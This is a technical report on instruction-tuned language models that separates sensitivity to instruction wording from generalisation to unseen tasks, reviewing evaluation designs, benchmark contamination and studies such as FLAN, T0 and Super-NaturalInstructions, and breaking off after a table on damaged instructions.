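# Separating robustness to instruction wording from task generalisation in instruction-tuned language models

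## Instruction tuning, tasks and wordings

Large language models are first pretrained on a very large body of text, from which they learn to predict, piece by piece, what comes next. In instruction tuning, developers train a model further on many tasks, each stated in a natural-language instruction and accompanied by example inputs with their correct answers. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a model on about sixty datasets in this way, hoping that it would also follow instructions for tasks it had not been trained on.

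A single training example gives the idea. One of the datasets in common use consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two questions ask the same thing. Take the pair "How can an adult learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming as a grown-up?" A developer can present it like this:

> Do these two questions ask the same thing? First question: How can an adult learn to swim? Second question: What is the best way to learn swimming as a grown-up? Answer yes or no.

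Or like this:

> I moderate a website where people post questions, and I merge duplicates. One person has posted "How can an adult learn to swim?" and another has posted "What is the best way to learn swimming as a grown-up?" Should I merge them? Answer yes or no.

The second version is based on a prompt in Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, in which the speaker is an administrator at Quora. The correct answer is yes for both versions. A person would hardly notice that the request had changed, but a language model may well get the first right and the second wrong.

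Suppose a model performs worse on Quora question pairs when one instruction text is replaced with another. If the tuning data contained these pairs under the first text but never under the second, the model lacks robustness to wording. A robust model's performance changes little when the wording changes and the task and items stay the same. If the tuning data contained no task of this kind, the problem may instead be task generalisation, the model's performance on tasks absent from the tuning data. Telling the two apart requires carefully defining what counts as a task, as the same task, and as absent.

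### The first collections

Three collections from 2021 and 2022 set the pattern for building and testing such models. Wei and colleagues, at Google, sorted 62 public datasets into twelve clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). They wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset and tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on the mixture. To test the resulting model, FLAN, they left a whole cluster out of tuning and evaluated on it, so each cluster they tested needed its own tuned model. Sanh and colleagues also started with 62 datasets, in twelve groups, but collected prompts through an open call. Thirty-six contributors at 24 institutions responded, and the collection grew to 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. The team tuned an 11-billion-parameter model, T0, and held out four types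 of task, including natural language inference. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) aimed for a wide range of tasks in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, for which 88 contributors supplied 1,616 tasks of 76 types. Each task has one instruction, made up of a definition (57 words on average) and worked examples, some right and some deliberately wrong. The team set aside 154 tasks for testing, 119 of them in English, and tuned a model, Tk-Instruct, on the rest, excluding any task that shared a source dataset with a test task. All three teams were studying task generalisation, and their main tests gave the model unseen tasks with unseen instructions.

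### Task, item, instruction, wording, template

The three teams differed considerably in how broadly they used the word "task". Sanh and colleagues used it for a general ability that a group of datasets tests, and they conceded that the grouping was "fuzzy". Their commonsense knowledge datasets, for instance, range from grade-school science to graduate-level theorems. Wang and colleagues defined tasks far more narrowly, which is how they arrived at 1,616 of them. Measuring the effect of wording requires the narrow sense, since a group of datasets has no single instruction to reword.

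Here, a task is a mapping *f* that gives each input *x* in a set *X* its correct answer *f*(*x*), with a fixed set or form of permitted answers *A*. Where several answers are acceptable, as in translation, *f*(*x*) is a set. An item is an input paired with its correct answer, (*x*, *f*(*x*)). An instruction is the text that specifies which task the model should perform on the item. Different instructions that specify the same task are wordings of that task.

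The instruction determines which task an input belongs to. Kung and Peng (2023) illustrate this in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* with a sentence about Jack, who played basketball after school, and the question of how long he played. Under one instruction, the model must judge whether the sentence contains the answer, and the correct reply is "No". Under another, it must name the kind of temporal question, and the correct reply is "Event Duration". Under a third, it must answer the question, and "1 Hour" is acceptable. These are three different tasks on the same input, whereas the swimming example had two wordings of one task.

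A template is an instruction with slots for the parts of an item. For natural language inference, Sanh and colleagues give the template "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", with *yes*, *maybe* and *no* as the answers. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) defines a template more formally as a function that takes a raw input and its label and returns two texts, the instruction and the expected response. Because a template also fixes the words of the answer, two templates can differ in their answers as well as in their instructions.

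A dataset can therefore have more templates than wordings, because some templates change the task. Up to three of the ten templates that Wei and colleagues wrote for a dataset turned the task around, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of judging one. T0 had about eight prompts per dataset on average, of which 5.7 stated the dataset's original task. Wordings are even harder to count in the large instruction sets that language models have since generated. Sadrieh separates two lines of work. In one, researchers keep the task fixed and have a model paraphrase the instruction; in the other, they have a model invent new instructions to cover more tasks. Only the first produces new wordings of the same task. Kung and Peng could not list a number of tasks for Alpaca, a model tuned on 52,000 generated instructions, because its developers had drawn no clear boundaries between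 tasks.

### Three kinds of novelty

A task, wording or item is seen if it is present in the tuning data and unseen if it is absent. A test can mix seen and unseen elements, but not in every combination. An unseen task has unseen items, because an item includes its correct answer under that task. An item's input may still have appeared in the tuning data, as the three tasks about Jack show, which is why Wang and colleagues excluded training tasks that shared a source dataset with a test task.

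An evaluation can measure the effect of wording by using a seen task, both seen and unseen wordings, and only unseen items. Seen items could bias the comparison in either direction. If the swimming pair was in the tuning data with the answer yes, the model might produce yes whenever those two questions appear, whatever text surrounds them, which would hide the effect of a new wording. Or it might have memorised the entire string, instruction included, which would give the old wording an advantage unrelated to how well the model follows instructions. The scores alone would not show which error had occurred.

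Memorised test items also have a large effect on scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. One was trained on 15,000 clean examples. The other was trained on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of six complete benchmarks, 13,735 examples in all. The second copy scored 10.8 points higher on average over those benchmarks (53.3 against 42.5), despite having slightly less training data.

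Leaving the exact test items out of tuning is not quite enough, because the tuning data may still contain what Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) call semantic duplicates. These look different from the test items but have the same logical core, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, they split several benchmarks in half, tuned the open model Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, exact duplicates raised accuracy by 17 points on the tuned half and 9 points on the other. On the logic puzzles of ZebraLogic, the gains were 11.5 and 6.5 points. On MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning, both halves gained about 20 points, with no difference between them. Tuning on material that resembled the benchmark items without duplicating them did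 not improve scores.

These figures can be used to separate, roughly, the effect of exposure to particular items from the effect of exposure to their task. The trained half gains more than the untrained half because the model has seen those items. The untrained half gains because the model has seen the same kind of problem, with its format and usual solution, which is what this report means by a seen task. On MuSR, nearly all of the gain was of this second kind. The separation is only rough, since semantic duplicates on MBPP helped the untrained half more than the trained half (7 points against 2), which no simple account based on memorisation would predict.

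### When two instructions state the same task

Two instructions are wordings of the same task if they apply to the same inputs, have the same permitted answers and the same correct answers, and neither adds a criterion the other lacks.

The last condition serves a practical purpose, even though a criterion that changes no correct answer leaves the mapping unchanged. Researchers can't work out *f*(*x*) for every possible input, so they rely on a finite set of items labelled earlier, usually under one definition. Adding a criterion to the instruction doesn't update those labels, so some of them may now be wrong. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, used nearly the same conditions to build a set of instructions for search, where the model judges whether a passage is relevant to a query. GPT-5.5 proposed paraphrases, which Choi screened by hand and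 revised where necessary so that each kept the same two-way decision and the same two labels and added no further requirement.

The conditions are easy to state, and the interesting cases are those that pass some and fail others.

| Pair | Same inputs | Same correct answers | Same permitted answers | No added criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Answers the query" / a stricter definition of "relevant" | yes | not for borderline passages | yes | no |
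| Answers "Relevant, Irrelevant" / answers "Yes, No" | yes | yes, after renaming | no | yes |
| General instruction / task-specific instruction | yes | only if the item settles the question | yes | depends on the item |
| Instruction / its negation | yes | no | usually | yes |
| Original question / paraphrased question, same instruction | no | yes, if the paraphrase is faithful | yes | yes |

Choi tuned models on three instructions. Under the shortest, a passage is Relevant if it "answers the query". The longest is stricter: a Relevant passage must have "a clear, dedicated answer", and passages that are loosely related or merely mention the topic are ruled out. For the query "how long do cats live", a passage about choosing a vet might mention in half a sentence that indoor cats often reach fifteen. That passage is Relevant under the short instruction, but the label is hard to defend under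 the long one. Most passages would get the same label under both, so the two instructions look equivalent, and Choi treats all three as descriptions of one task. Choi also warns that the instructions differ in both length and explicitness, so no effect can be traced to a single property. By the fourth condition, the short and long instructions define neighbouring tasks, and a difference between models tuned on them may come from strictness as well as phrasing.

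How much this matters depends on the measure. Choi ranks passages by how much more likely the model is to output "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". A stricter standard that lowered every passage's score by the same amount would not change the ranking, but a definition aimed at borderline passages may not lower all scores equally.

Some tests measure whether a system responds to an added criterion. InfoSearch, a retrieval benchmark used in *Every Clause Counts* (2026), has 600 core queries. Each comes with versions that add a condition, such as the document's intended audience, language or length, and reversed versions that ask for the opposite. One of its measures rewards a system for ranking the documents that meet the condition higher when the condition is added and lower when it is reversed. A system that gave the same ranking for every version would fail on this measure, even though it would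 be perfectly stable.

Replacing the labels "Relevant" and "Irrelevant" with "Yes" and "No" changes the permitted answers but not the decision. Sanh and colleagues' templates vary in this way even within a single paraphrase identification dataset. Some require the answers "Duplicates" and "Not duplicates", while others ask a yes-or-no question. The effect on a score depends partly on how the researcher obtains the answer. In free generation, the model writes text and a program matches it to one of the permitted answers. In forced choice, the program computes the probability that the model gives to each permitted answer and takes the highest. Forced choice guarantees a valid label, but the choice of label words can still affect the result. Wei and colleagues point out that the probability of an affirmative answer is spread over the many ways of saying yes, which can lower the probability of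 the word "yes" itself. It is safest to treat new labels as a change of answer format and to study them separately from changes in the instruction.

Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, compared instructions from the tuning data with new ones that graduate students wrote. The instructions from the tuning data were general; one begins "Pick one category for the following text" and then lists the options. The students' instructions for classification described the particular task. Whether a general and a specific instruction are equivalent depends on the item. A multiple-choice question about chemistry contains all the necessary information, so the general instruction loses nothing. But if the text is an argument and the options are "valid" and "invalid", a general instruction doesn't specify whether the categories concern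 logic, law or something else. The specific instruction adds that information, which should help. If scores still fall under the specific instruction, missing information cannot be the reason. If they hold steady, the extra information may have offset a loss due to the wording.

Negating an instruction by inserting "not" changes the task while leaving the text almost the same. In a two-way decision, the correct answers swap. In other cases there is no correct label, as with a negated instruction used by Sun and colleagues that in effect tells the model not to perform the task. Conversely, the two swimming prompts state the same task but share few words apart from the questions themselves. Similar wording is therefore poor evidence that two instructions state the same task, and an automatic filter that accepts paraphrases based on their similarity to the original will let negations through.

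**A paraphrased question.** In the last case, the instruction stays the same and the question changes. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, took 300 easy and 299 harder questions from ARC, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in grade-school science. One model reworded each question, leaving the answer options unchanged, and a model from another family answered it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.84 on the easy questions and from 0.89 to 0.83 on the harder ones. Mistral-7B-Instruct's fell from 0.84 to 0.74 on the easy questions and from 0.75 to 0.69 on the harder ones.

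People sometimes have this kind of result in mind when they say that models are sensitive to wording, but it concerns the wording of items, and the instruction to choose a letter never varied. The fall may well have a different cause from a failure to follow a reworded instruction. Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have been trained on the original questions and recalled the answers, in which case the reworded questions would no longer match the training data.

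The size of the fall is also uncertain. It amounts to a net loss of between 18 and 30 answers in each set of about 300. The automatic checks rejected paraphrases that were empty, too short or identical to the original, but they did not test meaning, and manual inspection found paraphrases that had added or dropped information. If one paraphrase in ten had become unanswerable, a model with 90 per cent accuracy that guessed among four options on those questions would drop about 6.5 points, which is as much as Qwen lost. However, the program used the original question when the retries failed, which would make the drop look smaller than it was. The study is reasonable evidence that rewording questions can reduce accuracy, but weak evidence of how much.

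### Degrees of "unseen"

In published work, "unseen" covers a range of cases rather than the yes-or-no distinction used so far, so two papers that both report results on unseen instructions may have tested rather different things.

A wording is unseen in the weakest sense if the exact string does not occur in the tuning data. Choi explicitly guarantees this for the ten instructions used to test the search models. But one of the ten contains the phrase "decide whether the passage answers the query", which also appears in the shortest tuning instruction, so a model could do well on it by recognising the phrase. A stronger sense also excludes near-duplicates under a stated rule, such as a limit on how many consecutive words a test instruction may share with any tuning instruction.

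The strongest sense of a new instruction in use is based on the model's own representations, the lists of numbers it computes from a text on the way to its output. Sun and colleagues measured how far the representation of each new instruction lay from its nearest neighbour in the tuning data. This has the advantage of measuring what is new to the model, whereas a count of shared words measures what looks new to a person. However, Sadrieh cites earlier work which found that models group prompts internally more by shared vocabulary than by shared meaning, so the distance between representations could largely reflect differences in the words used.

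Test tasks also vary in how much they differ from the tuning tasks. In the weakest test, the dataset is new but the type of task is familiar, as when a model tuned on one set of film reviews is tested on another. Wei and colleagues found that too lenient and counted a dataset as unseen only if the tuning data included no dataset from any cluster it belonged to. Because clusters can still resemble each other, they also removed paraphrase datasets when testing natural language inference, and they acknowledged that their clusters were somewhat subjective. Sanh and colleagues held out sentence completion partly because it might be too similar to natural language inference, which they were also holding out.

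Some unseen tasks also require a new form of answer, and a low score on them can mislead. When Kung and Peng ran T0 on the classification tasks in the Super-NaturalInstructions test set, it gave one of the permitted answers only about 65 per cent of the time. It scored 34 per cent, worse than the 43 per cent from picking a permitted answer at random. Restricting its output to the permitted answers raised the score to 51 per cent, so about a third of that score had been lost to answers in the wrong form. Models can learn the form from very little tuning. In the same study, tuning on one item per training task raised the share of validly formed answers on unseen classification tasks from 27 to 97 per cent. A task with a new answer format therefore tests at least two abilities, doing the task and answering in the right form, and a single score doesn't separate them.

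### When the tuning data are secret

Establishing any of these degrees requires inspecting the training data, which nobody outside the company can do for many models. When Wang and colleagues compared Tk-Instruct with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, they noted that they could not tell whether InstructGPT's training data overlapped with their test tasks, because the data were unavailable. If a model reproduces a test item word for word, that is fairly good evidence that the item was in its training data, but no behaviour shows that an item, an instruction or a task was absent. A low score may only mean that the model learned the material badly.

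Wordings are probably the hardest of the three to certify as unseen. A benchmark item is often distinctive enough that one can at least try to find out whether the model was trained on it. An instruction such as "Does the passage answer the query?" is so ordinary that any large instruction set could contain it or something very close. This problem affects even studies that look well controlled. Choi started from publicly released checkpoints (saved versions of a model) that had already been instruction-tuned. The ten test instructions were unseen only in the sense that Choi's own tuning did not include them; they or close variants may have appeared in the earlier tuning.

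Sanh and colleagues note that some web pages consist entirely of trivia questions with answers, so a model can have practised question answering during pretraining, before any instruction tuning. It therefore helps to reserve "seen" for the tuning data and to report overlap with pretraining data separately, as they and Wei and colleagues did.

Open training data let researchers check for contamination, but the check must be thorough. The Olmo 3 team published its training data, which it had filtered for benchmark items before training. Spiesberger and colleagues still found exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of the ZebraLogic test set in one of the tuning datasets, an error the team has since corrected. Semantic duplicates were more common and much harder to remove. Every MBPP problem had at least one, and none of the published filters they tested, which came from several developers,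 caught more than 6.5 per cent of the confirmed duplicates. To find these duplicates, the researchers had to compute embeddings of all the tuning data and use a second model to judge the closest matches, and even then they could search only a 1 per cent sample of the pretraining data. They could not search the training data of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, which is closed, so they tuned a clean copy and a contaminated copy from the same starting point so that any earlier exposure to the test items would affect both.

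## Why changing task and wording together hides the cause of a failure

A test can use a task that is in the tuning data or one that isn't, and the same is true of the wording, which gives four test conditions. Suppose a developer tunes a model on the Quora question pairs with the instruction "Do these two questions ask the same thing?" A test on fresh pairs with that instruction uses a task and a wording the model has seen. Switching to the moderator's version, which asks whether to merge two posts, makes only the wording new. The other two conditions use a task from outside the tuning data, with either a seen or a new wording.

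### The four conditions

Call the score with task and wording both seen the baseline. In any condition,

> score = baseline − task effect − wording effect − interaction

where a term drops out if the condition doesn't involve it. The task effect is the number of points lost when only the task is new, and the wording effect is the number lost when only the wording is new. The interaction is any further loss when both are new, beyond the sum of the two separate effects.

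| | Seen wording | Unseen wording |
|---|---|---|
| Seen task | baseline | baseline − wording effect |
| Unseen task | baseline − task effect | baseline − task effect − wording effect − interaction |

Many evaluations fill only two opposite corners of this table. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026), for instance, tests the tuned task with the prompt used in tuning and an unseen task with that task's own prompt. The difference between the two scores is the sum of the task effect, the wording effect and their interaction, and infinitely many combinations of the three produce the same sum. Adding test items makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate the three effects.

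The interaction is the score with only the wording new plus the score with only the task new, minus the sum of the baseline score and the score with both new. It can be negative. For example, a model might score 80 per cent on two-way decisions and lose 20 points when either the task or the wording is new. Adding the two losses would predict a score of 40 when both are new, but guessing gets 50. If the model falls to the level of guessing, it loses only 30 points and the interaction is −10. This negative value arises because guessing sets a lower limit on the score, so it is not evidence of how the model handles novelty.

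The task effect may also reflect a difference in difficulty. If the unseen task is harder than the seen one, the model would have scored lower on it even after being tuned on it. The formula isolates the effect of novelty only if the tasks are equally difficult, or if the researcher rotates them between training runs so that each is seen in some runs and unseen in others.

### Three models that lose 20 points

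The numbers in this table are invented. They are percentages of correct answers, and the tasks are assumed to be equally difficult.

| Model | Both seen | New wording only | New task only | Both new | Wording effect | Task effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 78 | 62 | 60 | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| B | 80 | 64 | 76 | 60 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 80 | 79 | 78 | 60 | 1 | 2 | 17 |

An evaluation with only the "both seen" and "both new" columns would show the same drop for all three models, from 80 to 60 per cent, even though their developers should respond to it differently.

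The new task accounts for 18 of the 20 points Model A loses. Tuning it on more paraphrases of its existing instructions would probably recover about 2 points, so its developer should add tasks instead. *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021) reports that models did better on unseen tasks when they had trained on more tasks, while models trained without the instructions showed no such improvement. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, found something similar with string rewriting, where a typical rule might be "replace *ab* with *c*", which turns *xaby* into *xcy*. Models began to apply new rules correctly once their training covered enough different rules, even with very few examples of each. Zhang and colleagues call this instruction diversity, but changing the rule changes the correct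 answers, so in this report's terms they varied the task.

The obvious remedy for model B is to vary the wording of each task during tuning. In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) generated a varied set of prompts, drew from it at random while fine-tuning, and report that the resulting models also performed well with prompts from outside the set. In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) paraphrased the instructions in the FLAN collection and added a training objective that makes the model's internal representations of equivalent instructions more alike. Accuracy with unseen instructions rose by a modest 2.5 per cent on average.

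Some remedies add tasks and wordings at once, which makes even a success hard to interpret. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* compares a version of T0 tuned on all the prompts with one tuned only on prompts that stated each dataset's original task. It reports that the extra prompts raised the median score on 9 of 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the variation between prompts on 8 of them. The paper presents this as a result about robustness to wording. However, some of the extra prompts set a new task, such as writing a plausible question instead of an answer, so the benefit may have come from the wider range of tasks.

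Model C handles new wording when the task is familiar and a new task when the wording is familiar, so neither effect looks worth fixing on its own. It may be relying on whichever part is familiar, which would leave it with nothing to rely on when both are new. Its developer could tune it on many tasks with several wordings each, or its users could specify the task by means other than the instruction, such as worked examples in the prompt.

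Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, provide some evidence that worked examples help when instructions are damaged. They tuned the language model T5 on Super-NaturalInstructions and damaged the instructions for its unseen test tasks. When they shuffled the words of the definition, the 3-billion-parameter model's score on classifying causes and effects fell from 50.0 to 4.2. With two worked examples in the prompt, it fell only from 48.2 to 46.5. But with the examples, the model still scored 45.9 when they replaced the definition with that of a randomly chosen task. So the examples probably helped by making the instruction unnecessary, which would not help a user who has only an instruction.

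### Why the gap requires a seen task

Testing all four conditions requires a specially designed experiment. Researchers who want to measure only the wording effect can use the top row of the table of conditions, where the task is seen.

1. The seen–unseen gap is the score under wordings used in tuning minus the score under wordings not used, on the same task and items.
2. An instruction written for one particular task enters the tuning data only along with that task.
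3. If a task is unseen, then, every instruction written specifically for it is unseen too, and there is no seen wording to subtract from.
4. If a task is seen, it has at least one seen wording. Researchers can write new ones and test the model with both on the same unseen items.

Therefore, as long as instructions are specific to their tasks, researchers can measure the gap on seen tasks only.

The second premise is the most open to challenge, since it depends on how developers assemble their data. It holds for the early collections. When Wei and colleagues held out a cluster of datasets, they also held out the templates written for those datasets. A developer could in principle add the text of an instruction to the tuning data without items or answers. The model would then literally have seen the wording, but it would have had no practice in carrying out the instruction, and any advantage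 of a seen wording comes from that practice.

The third premise is easy to overlook when a study calls one of its instructions "original". Gu and colleagues had graduate students write three new instructions for each of 23 test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and compared them with the original one. The model had not trained on any of these tasks, so it had never seen the original instructions either. On textual entailment, the smaller T5 scored 44.8 with the originals and an average of 52.7 with the students' versions. This result would be strange if the model had trained on the originals, but all the instructions were unseen, so ordinary variation between wordings is enough to explain it.

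The premise fails when a new task is so close to an old one that the same instruction works for both. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, used the same prompts on two collections of film reviews, SST and IMDB. "Do you find this movie review positive?" suits either. If a model were tuned on one collection with that prompt and tested on the other, the wording would be familiar and the dataset new, but the task would barely be new.

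General instructions are the more important exception. "Pick one category for the following text" works for sorting news stories into sport and politics or customers' emails into refunds and deliveries. Sun and colleagues note that one can "mix-and-match" such instructions among tasks of the same type. A model can therefore be given a new task with an instruction it saw in training, so the bottom-left cell of the table of conditions can be filled.

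This works only where the item and its options make the task clear. To keep the information in the instruction the same, the researcher should also compare two general instructions, one from the tuning data and one the developer kept out of it.

### What an unseen task can still show

An unseen task has no seen wording from which to calculate a gap, but a researcher can still write several unseen wordings for it and calculate the spread of their scores. Gu and colleagues did this with their students' instructions, adding two worked examples to each prompt. For the 3-billion-parameter T5, the spread ranged from 0.1 points on one category of task to 5.8 on textual entailment. This is useful to someone choosing an instruction for a new task, but it doesn't show whether a wording from the tuning data would have done better, because none of the wordings came from there.

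The spread also depends on how well the model can do the task, and low competence can push it either way.

A model that fails with every prompt has no spread in its scores across prompts. When Gu and colleagues tested their models with short prompts and no worked examples, on tasks mostly unlike those in the tuning data, the smaller T5 scored 0.0 on a task labelled "sum", with a standard deviation of 0.0 across prompts. The 11-billion-parameter version scored 11.4, with a standard deviation of 4.2. Judged on spread alone, the smaller model is perfectly robust to wording and the larger one is sensitive to it, even though only the larger one got any answers right.

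The effect is less obvious when scores are low but not zero. Ni, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness to Instructions of Large Language Models*, tested Alpaca on relation extraction, the task of naming how two people or things in a sentence are related. They treated relation extraction as an unseen task and question answering as a seen one. On the dataset RETACRED, Alpaca scored 42.7 on the question-answering version, with a standard deviation of 4.0 across four instructions, and 18.5 on relation extraction, with a standard deviation of 2.1. The standard deviation fell by about half, but the score fell by more than half, so the spread relative to the score increased slightly. Ni and colleagues describe Alpaca's results on relation extraction as about as good as random selection and warn against reading the smaller spread as greater robustness.

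Uncertainty can also make the spread larger. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on one item and 0.52 on another, a change of wording that moves each probability by a few hundredths won't change the first answer but may reverse the second. On a task the model barely knows, many items are like the second, so small shifts that would be harmless on a familiar task change its answers.

A model's scores will vary across wordings even if it is only guessing. If it in effect guesses afresh under each wording on 500 two-choice items, its scores will have a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 500). With 100 items, the standard deviation would be 5 points. This variation would look like moderate sensitivity to wording, even though no wording is better than another.

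Something similar may explain one of Choi's results. Before Choi tuned it for search, the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, ranked passages poorly and very inconsistently. Across ten paraphrases of the instruction, it scored between 0.20 and 0.48 on a 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, with a mean of 0.37 and a spread of 0.09. After tuning on the shortest instruction, the mean rose to 0.52 and the spread fell to 0.03. Choi correctly reports this as a reduction in sensitivity, but the model also became much better at the task, and the spread alone can't show whether it learned to handle varied instructions or only became more confident in its answers.

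Sadrieh excludes items that the model gets wrong under every template, so that constant failure isn't counted as stability, but this does little about guessing. With nine wordings of a two-way decision, a model that guesses independently each time will be right at least once on 511 items out of 512 on average, so nearly all of them stay in. The spread in scores across wordings on an unseen task is easiest to interpret when the average score is far from both zero and chance. Comparing it with the spread on a seen task is reasonable only if the model does about equally well on both.

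### Two objections

People bring new tasks to a model in their own words, so one might argue that the condition that matters is the one where both the task and the wording are new, and that a test on seen tasks measures something artificial.

The combined score is the right one for predicting how well a model will do on such requests, and breaking it down adds nothing to that prediction. But it doesn't help anyone decide what to do about a low score, because the developers of models A, B and C would all see the same 60 per cent.

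The objection also assumes that users' tasks are new. Many requests are for translations, summaries or sorting, which have been in tuning collections from the start, and only the user's wording is new. Suppose half of someone's requests are familiar tasks in new words and half are new tasks in new words. On the invented figures, model A would get 69 per cent right, model B 62 and model C 69.5. All three score 60 when both task and wording are new, so this person could not tell from the combined test that model B would do worse.

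A harder objection is that robustness on seen tasks may not carry over to unseen ones. Sadrieh holds that "robustness is only useful if it transfers beyond the training distribution", and so tests for it on unseen tasks. "Only" is too strong, for the reason just given, but the worry about transfer is justified. For example, new wording lowers Model C's score by 1 point on seen tasks but by 18 points on unseen tasks, from 78 to 60. Model C would have seemed robust if it had been tested only on seen tasks.

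One method Sadrieh tested penalises a model during training when its output probabilities differ between wordings of the same item. It made the model more consistent on the training distribution, but the improvement did not transfer to the test distribution. Sadrieh's validation data reuse the tasks and templates from training, while the test data have new tasks with their own templates. One would expect the improvement not to transfer if robustness were tied to particular tasks, but the new templates could also have caused the failure, alone or together with the new tasks.

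Leidinger and colleagues' results suggest that carry-over is unreliable even between seen tasks. They tested OPT-IML, an instruction-tuned model whose tuning data included both SST and IMDB, with prompts that differed only in grammatical features such as tense. The 30-billion-parameter version scored about 96 per cent on IMDB with past- or future-tense prompts and 90 per cent with present-tense prompts. On SST, with the same kind of review and the same prompts, scores for the three tenses were within 0.6 points of each other. In the 1.3-billion-parameter version, tense instead made a difference of nearly 6 points on SST and almost none on IMDB.

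Sensitivity did not always increase on unfamiliar material either. The larger model had been tuned on other question-answering datasets but not on the easy questions from ARC, and its scores on those questions differed by less than a quarter of a point across the three tenses. It scored about 71 per cent, far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so a floor effect is unlikely to explain the small difference. These results cover only one aspect of wording and one family of models. Still, OPT-IML's sensitivity on one dataset was not a reliable guide to its sensitivity on another, seen or unseen.

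A small gap between familiar and new wordings on seen tasks is weak evidence about unseen tasks. A model might achieve it by recognising the task from its items and ignoring the instruction, which would not help on a task it wasn't trained on. A large gap on seen tasks is more informative. If model B loses 16 points on a task it was trained on, with the same kind of items and only the instruction changed, the novelty of the task cannot be the reason. The model might still lose less on an unseen task, where it never had the benefit of a trained wording. Finding out whether the loss carries over means measuring the interaction between task and wording, which requires testing a seen wording on an unseen task as well as measuring the wording effect on a seen task.

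## Evaluations that change task and wording together

Most of the six studies in this section tested only unseen tasks with unseen instructions. None tested an unseen task with an instruction the model had seen, so none can measure the interaction between task and wording. The table shows which of the four conditions each study's main tests covered and how many wordings it had per test task.

| Study | Wordings per test task | Both seen | Only wording new | Only task new | Both new |
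|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | up to 10 | no | no | no | yes |
| *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* | up to 15 | only to choose a checkpoint | no | no | yes |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | no | no | no | yes |
| Gu and colleagues | 4, or about 8 short prompts | no | possibly, on a few tasks | no | yes |
| Ni and colleagues | 4 in each of two formats | no | probably | no | probably |
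| Sadrieh | 5 to 15 | yes | mixed with seen wordings | no | yes |

### The first tests on held-out tasks

Wei and colleagues averaged FLAN's scores on each held-out dataset over up to ten templates to estimate how it would do with a typical instruction. They also reported its score with the template that did best on separate development data. With templates chosen this way, FLAN outscored GPT-3, a larger model without instruction tuning, on 20 of 25 datasets.

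*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* concludes that instruction tuning substantially improves performance on unseen tasks. Its data support this where task and wording are both new, although the comparison between FLAN and its untuned version is slightly confounded. The untuned model was not suited to natural-language instructions, so the researchers gave it GPT-3's prompts, and the two models therefore differed in prompts as well as tuning.

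The FLAN paper's explanations for its results are harder to support from tests that change task and wording together. FLAN's average score on three held-out clusters rose as the tuning data included more clusters, and the paper credits the additional clusters and tasks. But each cluster brought its own templates, so the variety of instructions grew as well. The paper also found that tuning lowered scores on held-out tasks for models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. It suggests that learning some forty tuning tasks may fill a small model's capacity and leave little for new ones. A small model might instead have become tied to the exact instructions in its tuning data. Testing the tuning tasks with new wordings would have helped to decide between these two explanations, since only the second predicts a large drop in scores on that test.

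The T0 team scored every prompt that stated a test dataset's original task and reported the median and the interquartile range, the distance between the upper and lower quartiles. Sadrieh, who reuses the same 11 test datasets, counts between 6 and 15 templates for each in the team's prompt collection, including some that change the task. Scoring several prompts was an advance on scoring one, although the range compares unseen wordings only with each other. The team also scored T0 on held-out items from its training datasets, which is the baseline condition, but used those scores only to choose a checkpoint.

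*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* reports that training T0 on more prompts per dataset usually raised its scores on unseen tasks and made them vary less across prompts. Training on more datasets generally raised the median score but did not consistently reduce the variation. This hints that robustness to wording and task generalisation respond to different training.

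Super-NaturalInstructions has only one instruction per task, so researchers cannot estimate even the spread from its test scores.

### Damaged and rewritten instructions for unseen tasks

To fill that gap, Gu and colleagues altered the definitions of the Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks in eight ways. The table shows the percentage of answers that the 3-billion-parameter T5 got exactly right in two task categories, with the definition alone and with two worked examples added.

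| Definition | Textual entailment, alone | Textual entailment, with examples | Dialogue acts, alone | Dialogue acts, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.1 | 46.6 | 43.2 | 57.0 |
| Sentences reordered | 40.0 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 54.4 |
| 5 to 10 words replaced | 33.8 | 43.9 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Common function words deleted | 31.6 | 44.5 | 28.7 | 49.9 |
| All words shuffled | 8.6 | 41.5 | 7.8 | 49.7 |
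| Another task's definition | 1.2 | 28.3 | 2.7 | 33.8 |

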